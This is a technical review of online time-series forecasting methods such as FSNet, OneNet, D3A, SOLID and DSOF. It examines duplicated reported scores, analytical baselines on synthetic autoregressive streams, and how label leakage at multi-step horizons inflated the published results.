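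Some of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. FSNet's standard deviation over five runs was 0.199 on S-Abrupt at 24 steps and 0.128 on ETTh2 at 48 steps. Removing the memory changed the average errors by 0.091 and 0.078, respectively. If the version without memory varied as much and the runs were independent, the standard errors of these differences would be about 0.13 and 0.08. The best evidence that the memory helps comes from S-Abrupt at one step, where removing it raised the error by 0.343 and FSNet's standard deviation was 0.112.

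The results for different memory sizes don't form a clear pattern either. On ETTh2 at 24 steps, removing all 32 slots changed the error by only 0.002, but increasing them to 128 lowered it by 0.071. In an earlier version of the paper, 64 slots per layer gave an error of 0.711, higher than with either 32 or 128. It is also unclear why FSNet would need more than 32 slots on S-Abrupt, which has only three regimes.

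### Duplicate scores

In the ablation, several scores are identical for S-Abrupt and S-Gradual. At a horizon of 24 steps, FSNet has a mean squared error (MSE) of 1.299 and a mean absolute error (MAE) of 0.904 on both streams. At one step, FSNet without its memory has an MSE of 1.734 and an MAE of 1.024 on both. The naive version's MSE at one step is 3.318 on both, but its MAEs differ by 0.002.

The main results have the same problem. When forecasting 24 steps ahead, five of the seven methods each have the same mean squared error and mean absolute error on both streams, to three decimal places. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, since the streams are random and differ in length. The reported standard deviations differ, which suggests that Pham and colleagues ran both experiments but copied some averages into the wrong rows. An earlier version of the paper already contained duplicates,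 including identical scores for replay at both horizons.

Other entries also look misplaced. A test of FSNet's sensitivity to its settings lists an error of 1.760 on S-Abrupt at 24 steps, but in the main results that is FSNet's one-step error on S-Gradual. For the plain network on ETTm1 at one step, the main results list a squared error of 0.214 and an absolute error of 0.085. These are probably swapped, since every other convolutional method has a squared error near 0.085 and an absolute error near 0.2. If so, the plain network matched FSNet there.

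The released code doesn't obviously show which synthetic scores are right. The instructions from Pham and colleagues cover only the real datasets, as do those for OneNet, a later forecaster (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2023) whose code includes FSNet and its reduced versions.

If these are copying errors, their effect depends on which stream each number came from. If the error of 1.734 without memory came from S-Gradual, the memory slightly increased the error there, and the best evidence for the memory is lost because the result without it on S-Abrupt is unknown. If 1.734 came from S-Abrupt, that evidence remains, but there is no one-step test of the memory on S-Gradual. Similarly, if FSNet's 1.299 at 24 steps came from S-Gradual, the improvement of 0.091 on S-Abrupt compares results from two different streams.

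### What a constant forecast would score

Pham and colleagues report no simple baseline for S-Abrupt, so the baseline figures below are estimates calculated from their equations. The calculations use 0.4 as the fifth coefficient and assume that each regime is a stationary autoregression, that the noise variance is constant, and that scores are in units of the warm-up variance.

With a noise variance of 1, a stationary first-order autoregression has a variance of $1/(1-\varphi^2)$. This is 1.01, 1.19 and 1.56 for the three coefficients. The warm-up covers the first 1,500 steps, which consist of the entire first regime and half of the second, so its variance is

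$$\frac{1000\times1.01+500\times1.19}{1500}\approx1.07.$$

The online phase has 1,000 steps with coefficient 0.1, 1,500 with 0.4 and 2,000 with 0.6, for an average variance of 1.32. Always forecasting the long-run mean of zero therefore scores $1.32/1.07$, or about 1.23, at any horizon.

A perfect forecaster, which uses the true coefficient at every step, has a one-step error equal to the noise variance, so it scores $1/1.07$, or about 0.93. At $h$ steps ahead, the influence of the latest value has shrunk to $\varphi^h$, and the error is

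$$\frac{1-\varphi^{2h}}{1-\varphi^2}.$$

This gives an average score of about 1.21 over 24 steps and the online phase, excluding the few forecasts that extend past a change of regime.

The same assumptions give scores for other simple forecasts, including a linear forecast with its coefficient fixed at 0.21, the best value for the warm-up. They also give scores for the one-weight tracker from the earlier sections, which uses powers of its current coefficient at longer horizons.

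| Forecast on S-Abrupt | Source | H = 1 | H = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True coefficient at every step | calculated | 0.93 | 1.21 |
| One-weight tracker, step size 0.01 | calculated | 0.94 | 1.21 |
| Coefficient fixed at 0.21 | calculated | 1.05 | 1.22 |
| Constant | calculated | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Persistence | calculated | 1.34 | 2.36 |
| FSNet | reported | 1.391 | 1.299 |
| Replay | reported | 2.372 | 3.375 |
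| Plain online network | reported | 2.668 | 3.904 |

FSNet did better than the other networks but worse than a constant forecast. One step ahead, even persistence would have done slightly better than FSNet. On S-Gradual, FSNet scored 1.760 and 1.299. A constant forecast would score about 1.22 if the averaged processes have independent noise and about 1.24 if they share it.

The calculated scores are expected values, so the score on any one random stream will differ. For a stream of this length, the constant forecast's score has a standard deviation of about 0.06. FSNet's result at 24 steps is therefore too close to the constant forecast's to tell which is better, but its one-step error is 0.16 higher than the constant forecast's, which is harder to attribute to chance. Using 0.3 as the fifth coefficient lowers the constant forecast's score to 1.21. A larger uncertainty is whether the generator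 works as assumed. Pham and colleagues write that the previous values are "randomly generated", and the calculation is based on reading this to mean only that the series starts from a random value.

FSNet's error was also lower at 24 steps than at one step, although forecasting further ahead should be harder. This could be because it trained on values it had yet to forecast, or because training on 24 targets at once makes gradients less noisy. The version with 128 slots had an error of 1.213 at 24 steps, about the same as a perfect forecaster's. A large network is unlikely to have learned the coefficients that well from single samples.

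### Recovery from bad updates

At 24 steps, knowing the coefficient exactly lowers the error by only about 0.02 compared with a constant forecast, yet the reported errors range from 1.299 to 3.904. Nearly all of the difference between methods must therefore come from how much their updates harmed the forecasts. Pham and colleagues describe the plain network's output on S-Abrupt as random noise around zero. If that noise is unrelated to the true values, its variance adds directly to the error of the constant forecast. An error of 3.904 then implies a noise variance of about 2.7, more than twice the variance of the series.

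FSNet improved on the other networks by avoiding most of this harm. It may have learned faster, or its adapter may have kept forecasts close to zero by shrinking a layer's features. Zero is almost the best forecast at 24 steps. A lower learning rate might have helped the other methods in a similar way. Pham and colleagues searched over replay batch sizes, loss weights and FSNet's own settings, but the published search grid contains no learning rates.

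Memory could help only a little more at one step. The one-weight tracker relearns the coefficient after every change, yet it scores only about 0.01 above a perfect forecaster, so remembering the old coefficients could lower its score by at most that much. A deep network may lose more accuracy while relearning, but S-Abrupt can't show this while noisy updates do a hundred times as much damage.

The replay results support this interpretation. Pham and colleagues give the buffer size as 500 samples in one place and 5,000 in another. A buffer of 5,000 could hold all 4,500 samples of the online phase, and even with 500, reservoir sampling would have kept samples from every earlier regime. Replay still had about twice the one-step error of the constant forecast, so a lack of stored data is unlikely to be the main reason it did poorly.

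### Retention was not measured

Pham and colleagues did not measure FSNet's error on an old regime after it had trained on a new one. S-Abrupt would have made this easy. They could have saved one copy of the model at step 1,000 and another at step 3,000, then tested both on fresh samples generated with a coefficient of 0.1. The increase in error from the first copy to the second would have directly measured forgetting. Later studies of recurring regimes did test for forgetting.

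They also did not compare the error at a regime's second appearance with the error at its first. Their plots of forecasts on S-Abrupt come close to such a test, since they begin at steps 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000, when the three old regimes return. FSNet follows the series better than the other methods in these plots, but so might a method that learns any new regime quickly, even if it remembers nothing of the old ones.

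In S-Abrupt, only the regime with coefficient 0.6 allows a full comparison between the model's errors on its first and second appearances, because it is the only one that appears twice in full during the online phase. The warm-up contains all of the first appearance of 0.1 and half of the first appearance of 0.4. Even if the error were lower the second time, this would not prove that the model remembered the regime, because the network would have had 3,000 more steps of general training.

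### A test with continuous drift

A better stream would have a coefficient that moves at every step and a variance that stays constant. One example is

$$\varphi_t=0.5-0.4\cos(2\pi t/P),\qquad
s_{t+1}=\varphi_t s_t+\sqrt{1-\varphi_t^2}\,\varepsilon_{t+1},$$

where both the noise $\varepsilon$ and the starting value have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The coefficient rises smoothly from 0.1 to 0.9 and returns over a cycle of $P$ steps. The series always has a variance of 1, so a constant forecast scores 1 throughout, while a perfect one-step forecaster scores 0.67 on average over a cycle.

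Memory could help more with a short cycle than with a long one. With $P=16{,}000$, the coefficient changes by at most 0.00016 per step, and a one-weight tracker with a step size of 0.01 has an excess error of only about 0.004. With $P=400$, even a well-tuned tracker has an excess error of roughly 0.025, so a model that recognises the cycle could reduce the error more. Relearning would add more error if more inputs had moving coefficients.

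To separate the effect of remembering a cycle from the effect of more training, one could compare two copies of the same model. The first trains on the cycle above, then on a cycle with every coefficient's sign reversed. The second trains on the reversed cycle twice. Both then run on the original cycle. Since both copies have had the same amount of training, any consistent advantage of the first would show how much its earlier training on the original cycle lowers forecast error.

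## Model ensembles and drift detectors after FSNet, 2023 to 2024

FSNet adjusts a single network slightly at every step. Three later methods are meant to overcome its limits. OneNet runs two networks and reweights their forecasts, D3A retrains its network intensively when errors rise, and SOLID retrains only the last layer, using past samples that resemble the current one. At horizons of 24 and 48 steps, the original scores of FSNet, OneNet and D3A come from models updated on values that a live system would not yet have observed. This problem does not affect their one-step scores or any of SOLID's scores.

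### OneNet: two forecasters with changing weights

A network can combine all variables from its first layer, as FSNet does, or process each series separately. Combining them lets one series help predict another, but it also makes overfitting easier. *OneNet* compared plain convolutional networks of both kinds at a horizon of 48. The combining network had the lower mean squared error on ETTh2, which has 7 variables (1.183 against 1.307), but the separate network had the lower error on ECL, which has 321 (5.230 against 11.534). Neither kind was better throughout a stream.

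OneNet therefore runs one FSNet of each kind and forecasts a weighted average of their outputs. The weights start out equal and follow the exponentiated-gradient rule,

$$w_{t+1,i}=\frac{w_{t,i}\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_{t,i}}}{Z_t},$$

where $\ell_{t,i}$ is the squared error of forecaster $i$, $\eta$ is the step size, and $Z_t$ makes the weights add up to 1.

*OneNet* illustrates slow switching with an example of two forecasters. Forecaster A has a loss of 0 for 50 steps and then 1 for the next 50, while forecaster B has a loss of 1 and then 0 over the same steps. The table gives A's weight.

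| After step | η = 0.01 | η = 0.1 | η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.502 | 0.525 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 0.505 | 0.550 | 0.881 |
| 3 | 0.507 | 0.574 | 0.953 |
| 50 | 0.622 | 0.993 | almost 1 |
| 90 | 0.525 | 0.731 | almost 1 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

With $\eta=1$, the rule finds the better forecaster within a few steps, but 40 steps after the switch it still gives A nearly all the weight. The weights depend only on each forecaster's total loss so far, so B needs 50 good steps to cancel out its 50 bad ones, whatever the step size. Recursive least squares with a forgetting factor of 1 adapts slowly for the same reason.

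Resetting the weights every $K$ steps would speed up the switch, but it discards long-term evidence and requires a good choice of $K$. OneNet instead adds a learned correction $b_i$ to each weight:

$$\tilde w_i=\frac{w_i+b_i}{\sum_j(w_j+b_j)}.$$

A small two-layer network computes the corrections from the previous step's weighted forecasts and the observed outcome. If the weights are 0.95 and 0.05, for example, corrections of −0.5 and 0.5 change them to 0.45 and 0.55 at once. The network trains by gradient descent on the error of the combined forecast, although *OneNet* describes the approach as offline reinforcement learning. The network can respond quickly because it uses only one step, but a single step is weak evidence of a switch.

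*OneNet* reports that its method reduced average mean squared error by 53% compared with FSNet, from 1.594 to 0.747. The average covers four datasets and three forecast horizons, and the table breaks it down.

| Method | ETTh2, ETTm1 and WTH | ECL | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSNet | 0.322 | 5.409 | 1.594 |
| Both networks, equal weights | 0.268 | 2.867 | 0.918 |
| Both networks, exponentiated-gradient weights | 0.282 | 2.340 | 0.797 |
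| OneNet | 0.260 | 2.209 | 0.747 |

Most of the improvement came from adding the second network. Outside ECL, the exponentiated-gradient weights did worse than equal weights, and the full method was only 3% better than equal weights. The main comparison omits the separate-series FSNet on its own, so it can't show how much of the gain on ECL required an ensemble.

In one-step-ahead forecasts, where no future values leak into training, OneNet and an equally weighted ensemble had almost the same error on ETTh2, at 0.380 and 0.381. On ECL, OneNet's error was 2.351, compared with 2.030 for a frozen PatchTST, a transformer-based forecaster that processes each variable separately. At longer horizons, the leaked values made a large difference. Zhao and Shen (2025) found in *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting* that OneNet fell from best to worst of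 three models on ETTm1 when updates had to wait for the true values.

### D3A: detect a drift, then retrain

A higher fixed learning rate helps a forecaster adapt to drift faster but makes it more sensitive to noise. *Addressing Concept Shift in Online Time Series Forecasting* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents D3A, which tries to avoid this trade-off by making ordinary updates at every step and retraining the model intensively after it detects drift. D3A can be added to any online forecaster.

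D3A keeps a list $B$ of all losses since the last retraining. At each step it compares the mean of the latest 16 losses, $\tilde\mu$, with the mean $\mu$ of the whole list:

$$z=\frac{\tilde\mu-\mu}{\sigma/\sqrt{|B|}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the losses in the list and $|B|$ is their number. It raises an alarm if $z$ exceeds a threshold, so only rising losses count. D3A also retrains at fixed intervals even without an alarm.

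The published formula makes false alarms more likely as the list grows. The standard error of a mean of 16 losses is $\sigma/4$, but the formula divides by $\sigma/\sqrt{|B|}$. With a threshold of 1.96 and independent losses from a stationary stream, the chance of a false alarm at a given step is about 2.5% when the list has 32 losses and about 20% when it has 100. An implementation that follows the formula would retrain often even if nothing had changed.

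With the standard error corrected, the test has the opposite problem under slow drift. Suppose a forecaster's coefficient stays at 0.1 because its ordinary updates are too small to matter. If each loss is the average squared error over 12 independent series with noise variance 1, the mean of 16 losses has a standard error of about 0.1. Because the test runs thousands of times, assume the alarm requires a difference of four standard errors, or about 0.4.

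If the true coefficient jumps from 0.1 to 0.9, the expected loss rises by 0.64 and the recent mean crosses the threshold after about 10 steps. If the coefficient instead rises evenly over 8,000 steps, the expected loss after $t$ steps is $1+10^{-8}t^2$. The average of the whole list rises by a third as much as the expected loss, so even at the end the recent mean is expected to exceed that average by only 0.43. This is below the threshold, which has risen to about 0.54 because the losses vary more by then.

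A random fluctuation would probably trigger the alarm roughly halfway through the rise, after the error had grown for thousands of steps. With a stricter threshold, the detector could miss the drift entirely. D3A's scheduled retraining limits this delay. If the ordinary updates follow the coefficient closely, the loss barely rises and no alarm is needed.

The 16 recent samples available after an alarm are too few to retrain a deep network, and training on them alone could make it forget what it had learned. D3A therefore combines them with a much larger set of samples from before the drift. It adds Gaussian noise to each feature of the old inputs, with the same variance as that feature, and leaves the targets unchanged. It weights the loss on the old samples by 2 for datasets with many variables and by 0.1 for the others.

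Zhang and colleagues justify the noise with a linear model. For one input $x$ with mean zero, least squares on noisy inputs gives

$$\hat\varphi=\frac{\mathbb E[xy]}{\mathbb E[x^2]+\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the variance of the noise. The noise makes old inputs more like new ones if the new features are less correlated with each other, which is what their analysis assumes. It also assumes that nearly all the information about the relation between inputs and targets comes from the old data. The argument therefore covers a change in the inputs better than a change in the relation itself.

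In the one-weight case, the noise pulls the coefficient towards zero. Suppose the old coefficient is 0.9, the new one is 0.1, $x$ has variance 1, and both sets of samples have equal weight in training. Without noise the estimate is 0.5, and with noise it is 0.33, which is closer to 0.1. But if the old coefficient is 0.1 and the new one is 0.9, the estimates are the same, and the noise makes the forecast worse. The effect is milder with 60 highly correlated inputs, because the noise then mainly reduces the weight the model gives to small differences between neighbouring values.

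Across six datasets and three horizons, D3A reduced FSNet's average mean squared error by a third, from 1.179 to 0.786, but about 95% of that reduction came from ECL. Zhang and colleagues used the equal-weight version of OneNet, and D3A reduced its error from 0.735 to 0.608. In the leak-free one-step results, D3A lowered FSNet's error by 18% on ETTh2 and 19% on ECL, and by at most 4% on the other four datasets. It also lowered the average error when updates waited for the true values.

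The main results don't include a model that retrains equally often on a fixed schedule, so they can't separate the effect of detecting drift from the effect of extra training. Zhang and colleagues did vary the alarm threshold and found that more frequent retraining did not consistently help.

### SOLID: retrieve similar samples

In *Calibration of Time-Series Forecasting*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2023) found that the errors of a transformer trained on weekly influenza data averaged zero over the whole training set but not at particular times of year. To correct this, their method, SOLID, adapts the model separately for each forecast.

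Before using SOLID, they measure how strongly the model's training errors depend on context, such as the phase of the daily cycle. The score is an estimate of the mutual information between error and context:

$$\delta=\sum_c\frac{n_c}{n}\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\mathcal N(\mu_c,\sigma_c^2)\,\Vert\,\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma^2)\right).$$

Here $n_c$ of the $n$ errors belong to context $c$, with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$. The mean and standard deviation of all the errors together are $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and KL measures how much two distributions differ. If only the means differ, each KL term is $(\mu_c-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Chen and colleagues treat a score above $10^{-3.2}$ as strong dependence, which corresponds to a typical bias of only about 3.5% of the errors' standard deviation. This check runs once on the training data, so unlike D3A's test it can't detect a drift during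 the stream.

For each forecast, SOLID follows these steps:

1. Collect past samples from a limited search window, using only those whose full answers have arrived.
2. Keep samples from nearly the same phase of the dominant cycle.
3. Select the few whose look-back windows are closest to the current one in Euclidean distance.
4. Train the prediction layer on them for one pass, leaving the rest of the network frozen.
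5. Make the forecast, then start again from the original prediction layer for the next one.

SOLID thus stores old data instead of old weights. It makes a temporary set of weights for the current context and discards it after one forecast, so what it learns about one context can't overwrite what it learned about another. In *Unmix Drift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2027) note that SOLID's original setting does not focus on delayed answers, but its first step does account for the delay.

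Chen and colleagues explain the limited training as a trade-off between bias and variance. One set of coefficients for all contexts is biased if the contexts differ, while a separate set for each of $K$ contexts has $K$ times the total estimation variance. For two contexts with coefficients of 0.1 and 0.9, noise variance 1 and inputs whose squares average 1, separate estimates are better once each context has four samples. With 100 coefficients per context and the same overall difference between contexts, each context needs more than 300 samples. SOLID retrieves 5 to 20 samples on most datasets, too few to fit a large prediction layer from scratch.

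The gains depended heavily on the original model. On the Traffic data, SOLID lowered the mean squared error by 18% for ETSformer, a transformer forecaster, but by only 0.3% for PatchTST. A test that added the selection rules one at a time gives better evidence about memory. The table shows the mean squared errors for FEDformer, another transformer, at horizons of 24 weeks on the influenza data and 96 hours on Traffic.

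| Samples used for retraining | Influenza | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.241 | 0.574 |
| Most recent | 3.234 | 0.522 |
| Most recent with a similar phase | 2.953 | 0.520 |
| Similar phase and similar window | 2.707 | 0.513 |

On Traffic, recent samples gave most of the benefit. On influenza, they made almost no difference, but samples from similar conditions reduced the error by 16%. The search window for influenza was 100 to 300 weeks, long enough to include several earlier flu seasons. Two other transformers showed the same pattern, while recent samples alone also helped the remaining two. This is direct evidence that data from a returning condition can lower forecast error more than the latest data can, at least for a model that does not otherwise update.

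On most of the other datasets, the search window was only 500 to 2,000 steps. For hourly data, that is less than 12 weeks, so SOLID could not retrieve samples from the previous winter.

### What happens when a regime returns

The three methods keep old knowledge in different places, which affects what they can recover.

| Method | Where old knowledge is | Under gradual drift | When an old regime returns |
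|---|---|---|---|
| OneNet | Weights of two networks that keep training | Networks adapt, but mixing weights can lag | Networks have to relearn it |
| D3A | Current weights and samples from before the alarm | Alarm may come late | Buffer may contain mostly the wrong regime |
| SOLID | Original weights and a searchable history | Each correction starts again from the original layer | Helps if the search finds matching samples |

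Suppose a coefficient alternates between 0.1 and 0.9 every 1,000 steps. OneNet trains both of its networks at every step, even when one has almost no weight, so that neither falls behind. After 1,000 steps at 0.9, both have therefore adapted to 0.9, and no weighted average of them can restore 0.1. The mixing weights reflect which kind of network has done better but don't store the old regime.

When the coefficient returns to 0.1, D3A's old samples come from the period just before the alarm, when the coefficient was 0.9. Only a buffer longer than 1,000 steps would still hold the earlier samples at 0.1, and even then D3A has no rule for preferring them.

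With a 2,000-step search window, SOLID can reach those samples but may not select them. Euclidean distance compares windows point by point, so it works best when regimes differ in level or shape. If both regimes have mean zero and variance 1, the expected squared distance between two independent windows is 2 per time step, whether or not they come from the same regime. A similarity measure based on how strongly each value depends on the previous one would suit this stream better.

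SOLID has a different weakness when drift is slow. If the original model learned a coefficient of 0.1, and each correction starts from there and closes half the gap to the true value, SOLID uses 0.5 when the true value reaches 0.9. That is as far off as the EWC anchor in the earlier example. A simple tracker does far better because it keeps the progress from each step.

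## Training on answers not yet observed: the evaluation error and its correction

In the protocol that Pham and colleagues used for FSNet, and that OneNet and D3A adopted, the model receives all the true values for one forecast before it makes the next. At horizons longer than one step, this causes leakage, because the model trains on values that would not yet have been observed. Tests without leakage began to appear in 2023, and FSNet lost much of its lead in them.

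### A day-ahead forecast, hour by hour

Suppose the data are hourly, $H=24$, and the online phase starts at hour 0. The first forecast covers hours 1 to 24. The model then trains on all 24 true values, moves its window forward by one hour and forecasts hours 2 to 25.

| Time of forecast | Hours it covers | Latest hour used in training, original protocol | Latest hour a live system has observed |
|---|---|---|---|
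| Hour 0 | 1–24 | 0 | 0 |
| Hour 1 | 2–25 | 24 | 1 |
| Hour 2 | 3–26 | 25 | 2 |
| Hour 24 | 25–48 | 47 | 24 |

From hour 1 on, the model has already trained on 23 of the 24 values in each forecast. In general, successive targets share $H-1$ of their $H$ values, which is 96% at a horizon of 24 and 98% at 48. Once the stream has run for a day, the model has trained on the first value in each forecast as part of 23 earlier targets, the second as part of 22, and so on down to the last, which is new.

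At a horizon of one step, successive targets share no values, so FSNet's one-step scores are unaffected.

Lau and colleagues describe the same calculation but treat the forecast as made $H-1$ steps later. In their description, the model never trains on future values, but all except one of the values it "forecasts" have already occurred. Under either description, only one value in 24 is one the model could not have seen.

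### How much the overlap can help

A random walk, for which persistence is the best possible forecast, shows how misleading the scores can be. If the noise has variance 1, persistence has a mean squared error of $h$ at $h$ steps ahead, which averages 12.5 over a 24-step horizon.

A crude learner could forecast all 24 steps as the mean of the latest target it has trained on. Under the original protocol, that target contains 23 of the 24 values it is about to forecast. In a live system, the latest complete target consists of the last 24 observed values.

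| Forecast of the next 24 steps | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Persistence | 12.5 |
| Mean of the latest target, original protocol | 4.0 |
| Mean of the latest target, live system | 20.0 |

With leakage, the crude learner's error is a third of the lowest error that any real forecast could achieve, but without leakage it is much higher than the error of persistence. The example shows that the faster a model follows its latest target, the more it benefits from leakage. A neural network benefits less than the crude learner because it moves only part of the way towards each new target.

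This matters for FSNet because its adapter responds to an average of roughly the last ten gradients. Under the original protocol, those gradients contain information about nearly every value in the next forecast. In a live system with a horizon of 48, even the newest complete set of true values belongs to a forecast made 48 steps ago.

### The first tests with delayed answers

In 2023, an appendix to *OneNet* repeated the main comparison with delayed answers and one training update every $H$ rounds. FSNet's average mean squared error over four datasets and three horizons was 4.919, compared with 4.736 for the plain online network, 4.444 for DER++ and 1.883 for OneNet. FSNet beat the plain network in 10 of the 12 settings, but its average was higher because its error on ECL at 48 steps was 27.150, compared with 24.159 for the plain network.

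Zhang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on six datasets in their 2024 paper on D3A. The table gives the mean squared errors at a horizon of 48, first with all answers available immediately and then with delayed answers.

| Dataset | FSNet, immediate | DER++, immediate | Plain network, immediate | FSNet, delayed | DER++, delayed | Plain network, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2 | 0.846 | 1.157 | 1.183 | 12.624 | 17.334 | 11.074 |
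| ETTm1 | 0.127 | 0.208 | 0.283 | 0.502 | 0.465 | 0.535 |
| WTH | 0.223 | 0.294 | 0.302 | 0.489 | 0.431 | 0.504 |
| Traffic | 0.379 | 0.384 | 0.498 | 0.576 | 0.564 | 0.804 |
| Weather | 0.399 | 0.435 | 0.522 | 1.286 | 1.281 | 1.565 |
| ECL | 7.034 | 9.009 | 11.534 | 30.523 | 17.692 | 24.159 |

FSNet had the lowest error of these three methods on every dataset with immediate answers, but on none with delayed answers. With delayed answers, DER++ did best on five datasets and the plain network did best on ETTh2. D3A's extra retraining lowered FSNet's average error over all horizons from 3.785 to 2.533, but the plain network with D3A had a lower error of 2.379.

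These tests removed the leakage, but they also made updates much rarer. The online phase of ETTh2 has about 10,800 hours, so a model that trains once every 48 hours makes only 225 updates. A live system could update every hour, because after the first 48 hours one more complete answer arrives each hour. Some of the fifteenfold rise in FSNet's error on ETTh2 therefore came from too little training.

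DER++ may also have done well because updates were rare, since replay lets the model learn more from each update. So its lead over FSNet is not evidence that remembering old regimes helped.

### The corrected protocol

A leak-free test needs one rule. The complete answer to the forecast made at step $s$ may be used in training only from step $s+d$, where $d\ge H$. The delay $d$ equals $H$ if each observation arrives immediately, and it is longer if, for example, meter readings come in a day late. With $d=H$, the newest complete sample at step $t$ is

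$$(x_{t-H},\,y_{t-H}).$$

The model can train on this sample before it forecasts from $x_t$, so it can still update at every step. The forecast is scored at step $t+H$ or later.

Delayed answers increase the error that builds up during relearning. The one-weight learner of the earlier sections, with a step size of 0.01, can stand in for the first output of a 24-step forecaster, the one that predicts the next value. With immediate answers, relearning after a jump of 0.8 adds 32 to the total squared error, as in the first section. If the learner trains only on complete 24-step answers, its first sample from the new regime arrives 23 steps later than at a horizon of one. Each of those steps adds 0.64, raising the total to about 47.

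When drift is as slow as 0.0001 per step, the delay adds almost no error, because the coefficient moves by only 0.0023 in that time. Delay therefore makes memory more useful mainly after abrupt drift, and only if the model can recognise the old regime from its latest inputs, without waiting for complete answers.

The 23-step wait is partly unnecessary. The true value for the first output arrives one step after the forecast, long before the full answer is complete. The rule allows a model to train on each value as soon as it is observed, and two methods from 2024 and 2025 make use of this.

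### Act-Now and DSOF: learning from partial answers

In *Act Now*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) identified the leakage and found that without it, online updating can perform worse than not updating the model at all. Their framework, Act-Now, has a fast buffer for partial answers and a slow buffer for complete ones.

With a horizon of 4, the fast buffer works as follows:

1. At step 10, the model forecasts steps 11 to 14.
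2. At step 11, the first true value arrives, and the model makes a new forecast for steps 12 to 15.
3. The training target for the old forecast is the true value for step 11 followed by the new forecasts for steps 12, 13 and 14.

The forecasts that fill the gaps are called pseudo-labels. Liang and colleagues assume that a newer forecast of a given step is better than an older one because it uses more recent data. The slow buffer supplies complete samples from earlier in the stream to a copy of the model, which can train in parallel on another processor.

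Act-Now also keeps updating the model during the validation period, so that there is no gap in its training just before the test period. Liang and colleagues report average improvements of 28.4% and 19.5% on large streaming datasets. These figures are for the whole framework, which also includes a new forecasting model and a way of sampling large sensor networks, so they don't show how much the two buffers contributed.

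DSOF, by Lau and colleagues, uses similar pseudo-labels but has a different design. A main forecaster, called the teacher, makes a first forecast. A much smaller network, called the student, takes the look-back window and this forecast as input and predicts a correction, which DSOF adds to the teacher's forecast.

At each step, DSOF's slow stream adds the newest complete sample to a buffer, draws a random batch and trains both the teacher and the student on it. The fast stream then trains only the student, on a target made of the newest true value and the teacher's forecasts for the remaining steps. The loss weights the $j$th forecast step by $\gamma^{j-1}$, so distant, less certain steps count for less. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a horizon of 48, the one true value still has only about 10% of the total weight.

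Pseudo-labels are least reliable just after an abrupt drift. Suppose the coefficient of an autoregression has jumped from 0.1 to 0.9 and the newest value is 2. The next value will be 1.8 on average, but a teacher that has not yet adapted gives 0.2 as the pseudo-label. Only the observed values contain evidence of the change. A simpler alternative would be to compute the loss on the observed values alone.

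Lau and colleagues compared DSOF with plain gradient descent on delayed answers and with a delayed version of DER++, among other methods. They used 20% of each series for training, 5% for validation and 75% for the online test. The table gives the mean squared errors with FSNet as the main forecaster.

| Updates | ETTh2, H = 24 | ETTh2, H = 48 | Traffic, H = 24 | Traffic, H = 48 | ECL, H = 24 | ECL, H = 48 |
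|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen) | 19.326 | 23.412 | 0.761 | 0.824 | 473.965 | 481.403 |
| Gradient descent | 2.956 | 5.359 | 0.470 | 0.574 | about 50 | about 50 |
| DER++ | 2.726 | 5.239 | 0.411 | 0.449 | about 10 | about 10 |
| DSOF, fast stream only | 13.387 | 11.011 | 0.667 | 0.764 | 282.664 | 314.527 |
| DSOF, slow stream only | 3.220 | 5.267 | 0.364 | 0.402 | 5.514 | 7.132 |
| DSOF, both streams | 3.114 | 5.318 | 0.366 | 0.403 | 5.475 | 7.000 |

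Nearly all of DSOF's benefit comes from the slow stream. Adding the fast stream changes the error by less than 4% in these six settings. The fast stream may still help for short periods. In one stretch of ETTh2, it did better alone than replay alone for about 150 steps after a change, then did worse for the following 450.

The slow stream is a form of replay that seems to help mainly by making the gradients less noisy. It is not meant to preserve old regimes, and its buffer keeps only the most recent samples. Lau and colleagues found little benefit in storing more than 300 samples, which is less than two weeks of hourly data, and very large buffers could increase the error.

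Updated models mostly did better than frozen ones. Across seven main forecasters, six datasets and three horizons, DSOF had a lower error than the frozen forecaster in 118 of 126 cases, tied in two and did worse in six, five of them on ECL. However, the frozen forecasters were trained on only the first fifth of each series.

Plain gradient descent was much less reliable. For DLinear, a simple linear forecaster, it raised the error on ETTh2 at a horizon of 48 from 3.389 to 6.251. On Traffic at a horizon of one, its error exceeded $10^{14}$ with two of the three main forecasters, even though there was no delay. The training had diverged, which suggests that the learning rate was too high, so some of DSOF's lead over gradient descent may be due to poor settings for the baseline.

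By 2026, the criticism had spread beyond the papers that first made it. Liang, Li and colleagues write in *The Forecast After the Forecast* (2026) that methods that adapt forecasters during use, including FSNet, depend "to varying degrees" on future labels. They give this as one reason to freeze the main forecaster and train only a small corrector.

### FSNet without leakage

The most detailed leak-free results for FSNet come from Li and colleagues, who tested it as a baseline for their own method, Unmix Drift. At each step, every method could update on the sample from $H$ steps earlier. Li and colleagues tuned the online learning rates on the validation stream for each combination of dataset and backbone, and averaged the results over three runs.

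FSNet is built on a temporal convolutional network (TCN), so the fairest comparison is with plain gradient descent on that backbone. The table also includes a frozen PatchTST, the transformer from the previous section. Each cell gives the mean squared errors at horizons of 24, 48 and 96.

| Dataset | TCN, gradient descent | FSNet | PatchTST, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2 | 3.223 / 4.408 / 6.291 | 3.079 / 4.247 / 6.213 | 2.880 / 4.103 / 6.178 |
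| ETTm1 | 1.015 / 1.172 / 1.142 | 0.763 / 0.923 / 1.003 | 0.549 / 0.726 / 0.769 |
| Weather | 0.868 / 1.346 / 1.799 | 0.875 / 1.338 / 1.755 | 0.746 / 1.006 / 1.311 |
| ECL | 6.315 / 8.176 / 11.385 | 6.143 / 9.435 / 12.941 | 4.207 / 4.942 / 6.042 |
| Traffic | 0.452 / 0.509 / 0.576 | 0.458 / 0.517 / 0.574 | 0.378 / 0.386 / 0.403 |

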